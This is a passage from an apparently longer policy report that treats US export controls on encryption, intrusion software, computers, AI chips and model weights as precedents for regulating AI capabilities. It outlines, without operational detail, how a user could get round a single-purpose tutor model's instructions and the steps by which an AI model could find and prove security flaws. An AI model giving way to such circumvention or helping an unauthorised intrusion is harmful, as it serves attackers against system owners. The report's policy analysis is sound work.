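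In January 2000 the government lifted most of the limits on commercial sales. After a technical review, companies could export products with keys of any length to non-government customers in most countries. By October the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) listed email programs, browsers, games and word processors as examples of retail software with encryption. Mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits stayed in the main encryption entries until June 2002, when BIS (2002) let them move to less restricted entries after a 30-day review.

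### How the current entries work

ECCN 5A002 covers equipment that encrypts, and 5D002 covers the equivalent software. An exporter can follow BIS's outline of the rules as five questions:

1. Has the developer published the code? If so, the regulations usually don't apply.
2. Does the product use encryption to keep data confidential? Checking passwords, signing documents and preventing piracy don't count. Neither does encryption that supports entertainment or the management of medical records.
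3. Is the key longer than 56 bits? Common standards now use at least 128, so almost every product is over the threshold.
4. Is the product's primary function security, communication, networking, computing, or storing or processing information?
5. Is it a mass-market product? If so, it usually moves to 5A992 or 5D992, which carry far fewer restrictions.

The treatment of published code began with an odd distinction. In 1996 the Bureau left printed source code (a program's text as a programmer writes it) uncontrolled but controlled the same text on a disk. In 1997 the company behind PGP, an email encryption program, printed its source code in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Today the regulations don't apply to most source code that anyone can download free. Publishers used to have to email the government its location. According to *Commerce Eases Encryption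 Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, BIS has dropped that duty except for "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. A company that builds published code into its own product has made a new item and must classify it as a whole. (A 2025 US rule on AI model weights also left out published weights.)

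The primary-function question dates from 2010. In December 2009, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common dual-use lists, had decided to exclude many products in which encryption only supports some other function. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) put the exclusion into US law. BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5* gives the example of a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda. The entry's main tests don't cover the machine because its primary function is to sell drinks. They do cover a chat app, because it provides communication, but not an app that lets customers and mechanics exchange messages about car repairs.

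Whether a product counts as mass-market depends mostly on how the company sells it. Learn Export Compliance's *Guide to New US Encryption Export Regulations* lists the conditions: anyone can buy the product from stock through ordinary retail channels, users can't easily change the encryption, and they can install the product without much help. Authorities may also consider its price, its typical customers and the skill needed to use it, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's version of the shared text. Two products with identical encryption can therefore fall into different classes because one is sold in an app store and the other only through negotiated contracts.

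Exporters can usually ship products that remain in 5A002 or 5D002 under License Exception ENC, a standing permission that replaces individual licences. BIS's text of the exception lets them classify less sensitive products themselves and ship them at once. More sensitive products, including high-capacity network equipment, cryptographic chips and tools for breaking into networks, need a classification request. Exporters can ship many of these to close allies once they file the request, but must wait thirty days before shipping them elsewhere. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Cuba, and some sales to foreign governments still need a licence. BIS says that no level of encryption is "unexportable" within those limits.

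### A messaging app, a router and a game

Suppose three companies each want to export a product with 256-bit encryption. The first sells a messaging app in app stores. The second sells an office router through contracts with businesses, and the router can encrypt 200 megabits per second of traffic between branches. The third sells an online game that encrypts traffic between players and its servers.

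| Question | Messaging app | Office router | Online game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published source code? | No | No | No |
| Encryption for confidentiality? | Yes | Yes | No, since it supports entertainment |
| Key over 56 bits? | Yes | Yes | Does not arise |
| Listed primary function? | Yes, communication | Yes, networking | Does not arise |
| Mass-market? | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Result | 5D992 | 5A002, exportable under ENC | Outside the encryption entries |

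Small changes can alter these results, even if the encryption method and the key stay the same. If the app's developer adapts it for a foreign ministry, it becomes a product customised for a government. The developer must file a classification request, and it needs a licence to sell the app to the ministry unless the ministry's country is on a list of mostly allied countries. If the router's maker raises its encrypted capacity from 200 to 250 megabits per second, the router becomes "network infrastructure". The maker must file a classification request and report the router's buyers in most countries twice a year.

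In 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) counted games among retail encryption products, but it now lists them as examples of entertainment. A game is classified as EAR99 if no other entry on the control list describes it. For a game with encrypted chat, the exporter might also have to consider how BIS would classify the chat software if it were sold separately.

### The yearly self-classification report

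Of the three products, only the office router needs a yearly self-classification report. Since 2021 most finished mass-market products, such as the messaging app, have not needed one. The router's maker normally files the report, and resellers can rely on its classification. Before 2010 the maker would have had to submit the router for a technical review and wait thirty days before most exports. BIS replaced that review with the yearly report and company registration, and has since dropped the registration requirement.

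BIS's *Annual self-classification* specifies a spreadsheet with twelve columns. A row for the router might begin with its name, its model number, "SELF" for the manufacturer, "5A002" for the ECCN and "ENC" for the type of authorisation. The company picks an item type from a fixed list, which includes "access point" and "cellular", according to CustomsMobile's text of the rule. The other six columns give a contact person, telephone number, email address and postal address, and state whether any products contain foreign encryption components and where outside the United States the company makes its products. The company reports each product once. In later years, if it has nothing to add, it sends an email saying so.

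The company sends the report to BIS and to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. They receive it after the exports have happened. If the company first ships the router on 2 January 2026, the report is due by 1 February 2027. The spreadsheet lists the products and a person to telephone, but it has no column for the encryption method, the key length, any test result or the customers, so a reader can't tell from it whether the company has classified the router correctly.

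That may be enough for a router, because an official who doubts the entry can ask for technical details or buy the router and examine it. The company also has little reason to lie about a product it could export anyway. A false declaration would matter more near the 250-megabit threshold, where a truthful answer leads to a review and sales reports. For products above the threshold, the company must answer a technical questionnaire. If BIS does not object within thirty days, the company may use the exception, although BIS can pause the thirty-day period to ask for more information.

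### Bernstein and source code as speech

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn a text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages that turns a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The version he sent to the State Department could not encrypt anything until somebody added a hash function, but many of these were public. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the program, its instructions in English, or his academic paper about it. In 1995 it said that the paper was not restricted. Bernstein had shown how to make a controlled product out of an uncontrolled one, much as a user might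 complete an excluded task by asking permitted questions.

He sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The majority answered that expression doesn't lose its protection because it also has a function. They noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not give officials the power to license speech.

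The court also objected to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence for any export they found inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, and the rules gave no more specific criteria. They had ninety days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but there was no deadline after a referral. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that exporting source code was more like conduct than speech. He reasoned that most people who obtain an encryption program want to keep their messages secret, and that few could understand the code or would want to discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated Bernstein's own rights as an academic, but would not have struck down the rules for everyone.

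The majority called its holding narrow. It said that much software is surely not expressive, and it took no position on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government later loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. The case ended in 2003. *Junger v. Daley* gives firmer support to the idea that source code can be speech. In that case, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may still regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason.

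### Model weights and the First Amendment

The dispute has since extended to model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections regardless. These could resemble the protections in the withdrawn Bernstein opinion, which relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. *Freedman* required that the censor act by a short fixed deadline, that a court review the decision promptly, and that the censor go to court and prove the case for suppression. Judges disagree about whether the last requirement applies to every licensing scheme. Under a system with these protections, a regulator might have thirty days to object to the release of a model's weights, and the developer could challenge the objection before a judge.

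Declared classes could help such a system survive in court by limiting officials' discretion. An official who may refuse a licence only if a model scores above a published threshold on a published test has much less discretion than one who may refuse whenever release seems to harm national security. A class such as "advanced cyber capability", with no test attached, would restore most of that discretion.

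It is harder to argue that the weights themselves are speech. Lawfare's account of Bernstein's case stresses that source code is written in a language people can read. Weights are billions of numbers, and hardly anyone reads them to learn a method. They look more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit took no position. Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, but most people who download them want to run the model. Judge Nelson made the same point about encryption programs. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a commentary from mid-2026, accepts that code is speech but points out that governments already regulate many kinds of speech.

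*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) makes a broader argument about a model's answers. It holds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. If courts agree, the government could face a First Amendment challenge for forbidding a model to answer certain kinds of question for certain users, even if weights are not speech. A developer that restricts its own model would not face this challenge, because the First Amendment binds only the government.

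### When nearly every product has the function

Encryption does well on the separation test. A programmer can remove the encryption from a messaging app, or shorten its keys, and the app will still send messages. This let US companies sell versions of their software with weaker encryption abroad in the 1990s. They could not make encryption that protected banks but failed for smugglers. A programmer usually can't remove an ability from a general-purpose model as neatly as encryption from an app.

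An examiner with access to a product's code can also recognise the encryption and measure the key length. Identifying the primary function or deciding whether a product is mass-market takes more judgement, but a company can settle most cases from the design and the sales plan. The answers also stay fairly stable as a product is updated, and BIS does not require a new classification request for patches and upgrades that don't affect the encryption. An AI developer, however, could not assume that an update left a model's capabilities unchanged.

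The old controls did poorly on the limitation test because, by the late 1990s, a foreign government that wanted to hide its messages could buy a foreign product or rebuild a program from published code. The current rules do little to limit access to ordinary encryption outside the embargoed countries. They mainly restrict exports of a few kinds of product or to a few kinds of customer, and keep officials informed.

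Encryption remained a controlled class because officials stopped relying on the function alone. Once almost every program could encrypt, they identified the exports that concerned them by also considering the product's purpose, how the company sold it, how much traffic it could handle and who was buying. A class of AI capability could also become too broad as more models acquire it. If a regulator lists models that can find security flaws in software when only three can, and two hundred can a few years later, the regulator will have to license all of them, raise the threshold or write exemptions.

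The primary-function exemption would be of little use for a general-purpose model. BIS describes a primary function as a product's obvious or main purpose, or as the function that does not exist to support others. In one of its examples, a child's laptop that connects only to one site for reading lessons falls outside the entry's main tests because its function is teaching, while an ordinary laptop falls inside them because its function is general-purpose computing. A model that translates contracts, repairs programs and plans holidays is like the ordinary laptop, since none of those tasks exists to support the others.

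A regulator could instead exempt single-purpose products built on a model, such as a reading tutor. But unlike the child's laptop, which can't reach other sites, a tutor may contain a complete general-purpose model with instructions to discuss only reading. A pupil who gets round the instructions can ask it to look for security flaws. In a similar case under the encryption rules, BIS concludes that an exercise bike with a built-in web browser is not controlled, but only after checking that the browser would be a mass-market product on its own. A regulator that treated the tutor the same way would have to classify the model inside it.

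## Intrusion software: a definition that also covered defenders' tools

In 2013 a group of governments tried to restrict the trade in spyware by describing the techniques that spyware uses. People who find and repair security flaws use many of the same techniques, so the description also covered their tools and some of their correspondence. The governments rewrote the control in 2017, and whether an export needs a licence now depends largely on who receives it and how they will use it.

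### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its 2013 entry

The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agreed on the 2009 change to the encryption entries, had 41 member states in 2015. The members drew up their first common lists of conventional arms and dual-use items in 1996 and have revised them every year since, according to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Each change needs consensus, and each member then writes it into its own law. A member that finds a mistake in the agreed text must either persuade all the others to correct it or depart from the common list.

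In December 2013 the members added entries on "intrusion software". Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement illustrate the kind of attack they had in mind: an attacker hides code on somebody's computer, everything looks normal to the owner, and the attacker then carries out the planned actions. The definition has four conditions, combined as (A or B) and (C or D). Software is intrusion software if somebody specially designed or modified it to do A or B, and it also does C or D:

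- A: avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls
- B: defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer
- C: extract data from a computer or other network-capable device, or modify data on it
- D: change the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions supplied from outside

Some products are exempt, including debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices. But none of the four conditions mentions the software's purpose or the device owner's consent. Spyware that hides from a phone's security software and copies messages meets A and C. A researcher's demonstration of a flaw typically gets past a program's protections and makes the program do something harmless, such as opening the Windows calculator, which meets B and D.

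The members controlled the equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software (ECCNs 4A005 and 4D004 on the US list), and the know-how for developing it (4E001.c), but chose not to control intrusion software itself. Under these entries, the console an operator uses to install and control spyware therefore needed a licence, but an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) did not. Access Now, a digital rights group, attributes part of the confusion over the entries to this distinction.

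The separation is also unclear in some programs. Code planted on a target computer may itself send commands to other intrusion software, so it fits both descriptions. BIS later decided in *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that the classification as intrusion software takes precedence, which keeps such code outside the controlled entries.

### The US proposal of May 2015

The European Union adopted the entries in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed its own version, which would have required a licence for exports to any country but Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS stated that the entries covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack a network and find its weak points, usually at the owner's request. They also covered unpublished research on how to exploit flaws. BIS would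 normally have refused a licence for anything with "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

BIS received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2021), their three main complaints were that the entries covered more than their drafters intended, that the licences would burden legitimate security work, and that the control on know-how could cripple research. Google (2015) expected to need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, bug-tracking systems and even conversations. Privacy International (2018), which campaigns against government surveillance, also told BIS that many tools that seem offensive are vital to defence. It wanted BIS to require licences only for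 well-defined surveillance technologies, with explicit exceptions for research.

BIS had said that it knew of no defensive products, apart from penetration-testing tools, that the rule would cover, and it asked for examples. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, supplied several:

- Malware sandboxes, in which defenders run captured malicious software and exchange messages with it to learn how it works. Most antivirus products contain one.
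- Recovery tools for victims of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Cisco had released a tool that exploited a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover the key.
- Deliberately vulnerable programs that teachers and competition organisers use to train defenders.
- Programs that find flaws automatically and prove each one by generating a working exploit.

Bratus also objected to the line BIS drew between finding a flaw and exploiting it. In its published answers, BIS said that information about a flaw and its causes would need no licence, but that technical data for building an exploit that reliably defeats a computer's protections would. Bratus replied that software makers give low priority to flaws that existing protections already block. The reports they most need show that an attack works despite the protections, and BIS proposed to control the information in those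 reports. US rules also treat sharing controlled know-how with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so Bratus could have needed licences to discuss it with some of his graduate students.

### The 2017 text and License Exception ACE

The United States dropped the proposal and returned to the Wassenaar negotiations in 2016 and 2017. The members published three main changes in December 2017:

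1. "Command and control" replaced the wording about operating intrusion software or communicating with it. A malware sandbox communicates with intrusion software but does not usually command it, so most sandboxes should now fall outside the entry.
2. The control on know-how no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for getting it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information with the people responsible for dealing with an attack.
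3. Software that only installs updates became exempt if it acts with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator and does not leave intrusion software behind.

None of these changes altered the four conditions in the definition. BIS adopted the new text in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. BIS also created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets companies export these items to most countries without a licence. According to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the exception is unavailable in four situations:

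- The item is going to an embargoed country.
- The recipient is a government body, or somebody acting for one, from a country on any of five US lists of concern. There are narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
- The recipient is a private user in a country that the US lists for national security concerns or an arms embargo, such as China. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies can still receive most of the items, and so can private users who need them for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
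- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to affect an information system, or the information in it, without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

BIS had to amend the exception within months. The encryption entries take precedence, and they had their own exception, ENC, without the condition on unauthorised use. An exporter could therefore have escaped that condition by adding encryption to a hacking tool. In May 2022 BIS added the condition to ENC for hacking tools with encryption, according to the Federal Register (2022). A company commented that the rule would discourage collaboration, because its staff would have to check whether foreign researchers had government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement.

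### A bug report and a spyware sale

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds an unknown flaw in a router made by a German company and privately sends the company four items. The table compares how the 2015 proposal and the rule now in force would treat each item, assuming none contains encryption.

| What she sends | 2015 proposal | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw and its cause | No licence | No licence |
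| An exploit that proves the flaw is real | No licence | No licence |
| Notes on making the exploit work reliably despite the router's protections | Licence | No licence, as vulnerability disclosure |
| An unpublished program, built to generate such exploits | Licence | No licence, under ACE |

Under the proposal, BIS would probably have refused the licences, because the flaw was a zero-day. The researcher could have sent the router's maker proof of the flaw but not her full explanation of how an attacker would use it. Under the current rule she can send everything. If the maker were a private company in China, she could still send the notes, and she could send the program if the purpose was to fix the flaw. She could send the notes to a Chinese government agency for the same purpose, but she would need a licence to send it the program.

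Suppose a US company sells a phone-surveillance system to a foreign police force. The system includes a console for officers and a hidden program that they plant on a suspect's phone to copy messages. Under the 2015 proposal, the company would have needed a licence to export the console to any country except Canada. BIS would probably have treated the system as having rootkit capabilities, because the planted program hides itself, and refused the licence.

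The company still needs a licence under the current rule. A police force is a government user, so ACE is unavailable if the force's country is on any of the five lists of concern. The narrow exceptions do not cover spying on suspects. France is on none of the lists, but ACE also excludes sales when the company knows the system will be used on phones without the owners' authorisation. The company knows French officers would use it this way, and the condition, read literally, makes no exception for a search warrant. The system may also fall under older controls on equipment for secretly intercepting communications, which take precedence and require a licence for every country.

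The revision therefore exempted the bug report but still controlled the spyware sale, although it did not change the definition of intrusion software. BIS describes the exemptions for disclosure and incident response as "qualified exclusions" that depend on the end use and the end user. The researcher would need a licence to send the same notes to a friend in China who was not responsible for fixing the router, because the exemption would not apply.

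In another BIS example, a US specialist trains the security staff of a partner company in a country on the national security list. The specialist can share controlled software and know-how with the staff under ACE. If a few of that country's officials also attend, the specialist needs a licence for the same course.

### Did the revision work?

The revision fixed much of the problem for defenders. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), from a publication for malware researchers, welcomed the new text. BIS's 2021 rule received only 12 comments. BIS estimated that the new entries on intrusion software would lead to about 50 licence applications a year, while about 1,010 shipments would qualify for ACE. That is far below Google's forecast for a single company in 2015. But the estimate is weak evidence, because BIS had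 no shipment records for the new entries and had to extrapolate from other trade data.

The exemptions still drew complaints because they cover only exchanges with people responsible for a repair or a response. Commenters pointed out that researchers often share information about attacks in general, before anyone has a particular flaw to fix. BIS answered that much of this sharing, such as describing attackers' tactics, needed no licence anyway. The law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), called ACE "highly fact-specific" and expected it to help with only a narrow subset of exports. A researcher working alone, without the lawyers a large company can pay to work through the conditions, may decide not to share the information.

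There is much less evidence on spyware sales, and most of it concerns individual companies. In 2012, a year before the Wassenaar members agreed on the new entries, Britain told the spyware maker Gamma that it needed licences for its FinSpy product because it contained encryption. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of the Milan spyware company Hacking Team, which then had to apply separately for sales outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of the FinFisher group, which had taken over FinSpy, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. These cases show that governments used licensing against spyware companies, but they don't show whether total sales fell, because customers could turn to another supplier.

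A licence requirement also does little to stop a sale that the government wants. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but controls the items on its lists, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of US goods and software to named organisations. Like the catch-all rules, the listing depended on what officials knew about the company's conduct.

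The entries also do not cover services. BIS says that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, even if the client is abroad. The client gets the results without receiving the tool, much as Chinese companies could rent computing power on chips they were not allowed to buy.

### Finding a flaw with an AI model

Someone who wants to repair a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it begin in the same way. Both would ask an AI model to:

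1. read the program and look for places where it handles input carelessly
2. write an input that makes the program fail
3. work out why it failed
4. check whether an attacker could use the failure to take control despite the program's protections
5. write an exploit to prove it.

A defender then writes a fix and reruns the exploit to check that it no longer works. An attacker instead hides the exploit, delivers it to a victim and takes control of the victim's computer. A class called "finding and proving security flaws" would contain all five shared steps, so a regulator could not permit or exclude it for the defender without doing the same for the attacker. China's 2026 draft technology list, discussed in a later section, proposes entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery that have the same problem.

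A regulator could permit the five shared steps and exclude only hiding, delivery and control, as the 2017 text partly did by concentrating on command and control. This would hinder only attackers who needed the model's help with the excluded steps. Suppose the model completes the five shared steps 60% of the time, and a skilled attacker then completes the rest without it 90% of the time. If the two stages are independent, the attack succeeds 54% of the time. The restriction would also affect penetration testers, who hide and deliver exploits to test whether a client's defences detect them.

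Another problem is that the US entry covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate intrusion software. This wording suits a program built to produce exploits, but a general-purpose model may write better exploits and still fall outside the entry because its developer designed it for many kinds of task. A version trained further to write exploits would be more likely to fall inside, so two models that do equally well on the same test could belong to different classes.

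Penetration testers and intruders can take all the same steps, but testers have the system owner's permission. An exporter can ask who the customer is and what the product is for, and the export rules give it reasons to check. When a user asks an AI model to test a program, the code doesn't show whether the user owns the computers that run it. Developers that restrict how much their released models help with hacking can ask users for proof of identity or of a client's permission, but neither prevents an approved user from passing the resulting exploit to someone else.

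## Computing power: thresholds for computers, chips and model weights

The 2013 definition of intrusion software described techniques that defenders also used. Officials who control computers have mostly set limits on how fast a machine can calculate instead of describing tasks, because they expect the most worrying jobs to need the fastest machines. With such a limit, they don't have to list every dangerous use in advance, and a manufacturer can work out from a design whether a product exceeds it. But the limit also covers every harmless job that needs the same speed, and misses dangerous jobs that can run on slower machines. US officials used such limits first for whole computers, then for AI chips and, in January 2025, for the weights of AI models.

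### Computers: from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

For export control, the US measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An operation is a simple step such as an addition, and "theoretical" means that the figure came from the machine's design, not from timing it at work. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress.

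In 1996 the department sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell computers of any speed to Western Europe and Japan, and none to Iran or North Korea. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table's figures from 1996 onwards are the speeds above which a sale to a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed an individual licence. The two earlier figures are the department's general definitions of a high-performance computer.

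| Year | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in Tier 3 had a lower limit, which was 2,000 MTOPS at first and 6,500 from early 2000. The government abolished this separate limit in October 2000.

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, as ordinary machines kept passing it. In July 1999 the White House found that widely available systems had already passed the levels set in 1995. The Arms Control Association reported that a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 within a year. The government had by then promised to review its limits every six months, and the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP*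 (2000) repeated this policy when the limit rose to 28,000. The last increase, announced in the White House's *Statement by the Deputy Press Secretary* (2002), reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips ran at about 190,000 MTOPS, and the new limit was just high enough for companies to sell that server to China.

Military uses were at least as dangerous as before. McLoughlin and Fergusson reprint a table by Stanford researchers that lists the computing speeds needed for different applications. Simulating a nuclear blast took roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, and three-dimensional modelling of nuclear weapons took 46,000 to 76,000. The most demanding use, processing signals from arrays of sensors towed behind ships, took more than 120,000. The 2002 limit was higher than every speed in the table. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting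 Office (GAO), found that the administration had based its increases on which computers were available and had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each speed.

A computer's speed was also only a rough indication of what a buyer could do with it. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS supercomputer, and the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. Simulating a modern nuclear weapon takes data from real tests as well as a fast computer, and few countries have that data. A machine running at 20,000 to 22,000 MTOPS could forecast the weather or model the effect of explosions on underground bunkers, so no limit on speed could permit one use and exclude the other.

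Buyers could get round the limit by linking small computers into a cluster. Ten machines of 6,000 MTOPS each have a combined theoretical speed of 60,000 MTOPS, although slow connections between them may waste much of it. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were doing this. In 2000 and 2001 the GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, all recommended abandoning MTOPS. Supporters of MTOPS replied that it gave companies and officials a common number, and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

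The Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed on a replacement in December 2005, called adjusted peak performance. In February 2006 President George W. Bush set the level at which exporters had to notify the government at 0.75 weighted teraflops, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second on numbers with decimal points. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications at a precision of 64 bits or more, which many scientific simulations need, and weights them by type of processor:

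APP = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

where R is a processor's speed and w is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A computer with 300 ordinary processors of 8 billion calculations per second each has a raw speed of 2.4 teraflops and a weighted speed of 0.72, just under the limit. With vector processors of the same raw speed it would score 2.16. The weights brought the number closer to the work that worried officials, but it was still a speed, and ordinary computers would eventually exceed it too.

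### Chips: the A800 and H800

In October 2022 BIS applied the same idea to the chips that train AI models. It wanted to keep China's military and intelligence services from building advanced AI systems for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The main entry for these chips, ECCN 3A090, had two conditions, and a chip had to meet both:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, where the score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved
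- a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second

The second condition targeted the exchange of data between chips, which training a large model requires. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but has a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It made the H800 from the newer H100 in the same way.

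| Chip | Processing score | Connection (GB/s) | In the class, October 2022? | In the top class, October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 had more than three times the processing score of the controlled A100 but needed no licence under the entry because its connection to other chips was slower. A slower connection makes training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by having the chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024.

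The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the connection condition in October 2023. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the limits that replaced it. A chip is in the top class if its score, now called total processing performance, is at least 4,800, or if the score is at least 1,600 and the "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The second condition stops a designer from avoiding the 4,800 limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Four chips with a score of 1,700 and an area of 250 square millimetres would each be far below 4,800, but their density of 6.8 puts them in the top class.

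A lower class covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both groups. It calculated much more slowly than the H800, but its memory was faster than the H100's, and faster memory helps a company run a finished model for many users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China anyway, and some months later it agreed to grant licences. As with the Iraqi furnaces, officials used a notice to one company to control a product that no list entry covered.

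Processing speed does well on the recognition test because anyone with a chip's specifications can calculate the chip's score. It does no better than MTOPS did on the separation test, because a chip fast enough to train a translation model is also fast enough to train one that writes exploits.

### Model weights: ECCN 4E091

BIS published the *Framework*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of the Biden administration. It extended the licence requirement for top-class chips to the whole world. Companies in the United States and eighteen allied countries and territories could get most chips without a licence if they accepted certain conditions. Most other countries would receive a yearly allocation of computing power. The strict rules for China and other arms-embargoed countries did not change.

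The rule also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of unpublished AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The entry included weights trained abroad if the developer used advanced chips subject to US rules. Companies based in the allied countries could export weights to most destinations without a licence if they protected them against theft. BIS would by default refuse licences for destinations outside the allied countries.

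A common rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls outside the entry. The same model with 50 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ and falls inside. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, if the chips achieved 40% of their top speed. That is hard to hide, and a developer has to plan for it.

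BIS wanted to control weights partly because anyone who has them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and because they are easy to copy, so a single theft could spread them permanently. It needed a way to decide which weights were dangerous enough to control, and it called training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a fixed design, models trained with more operations perform better. It also said it would consider better measures as they became available.

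BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because it expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to do things that threaten national security. Developers and users around the world already had models trained with fewer operations, so BIS thought that controlling those would achieve nothing. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

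A developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed the threshold, because it plans how much computation to use. Tests of capabilities can't provide that advance knowledge. After training, an examiner who has only the weights can't work out how much computation was used. The file shows the number of weights but not the number of training tokens, so a 400-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens looks much like one trained on 50 trillion. The examiner would need the developer's records or logs from the data centre.

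### Open weights and further training

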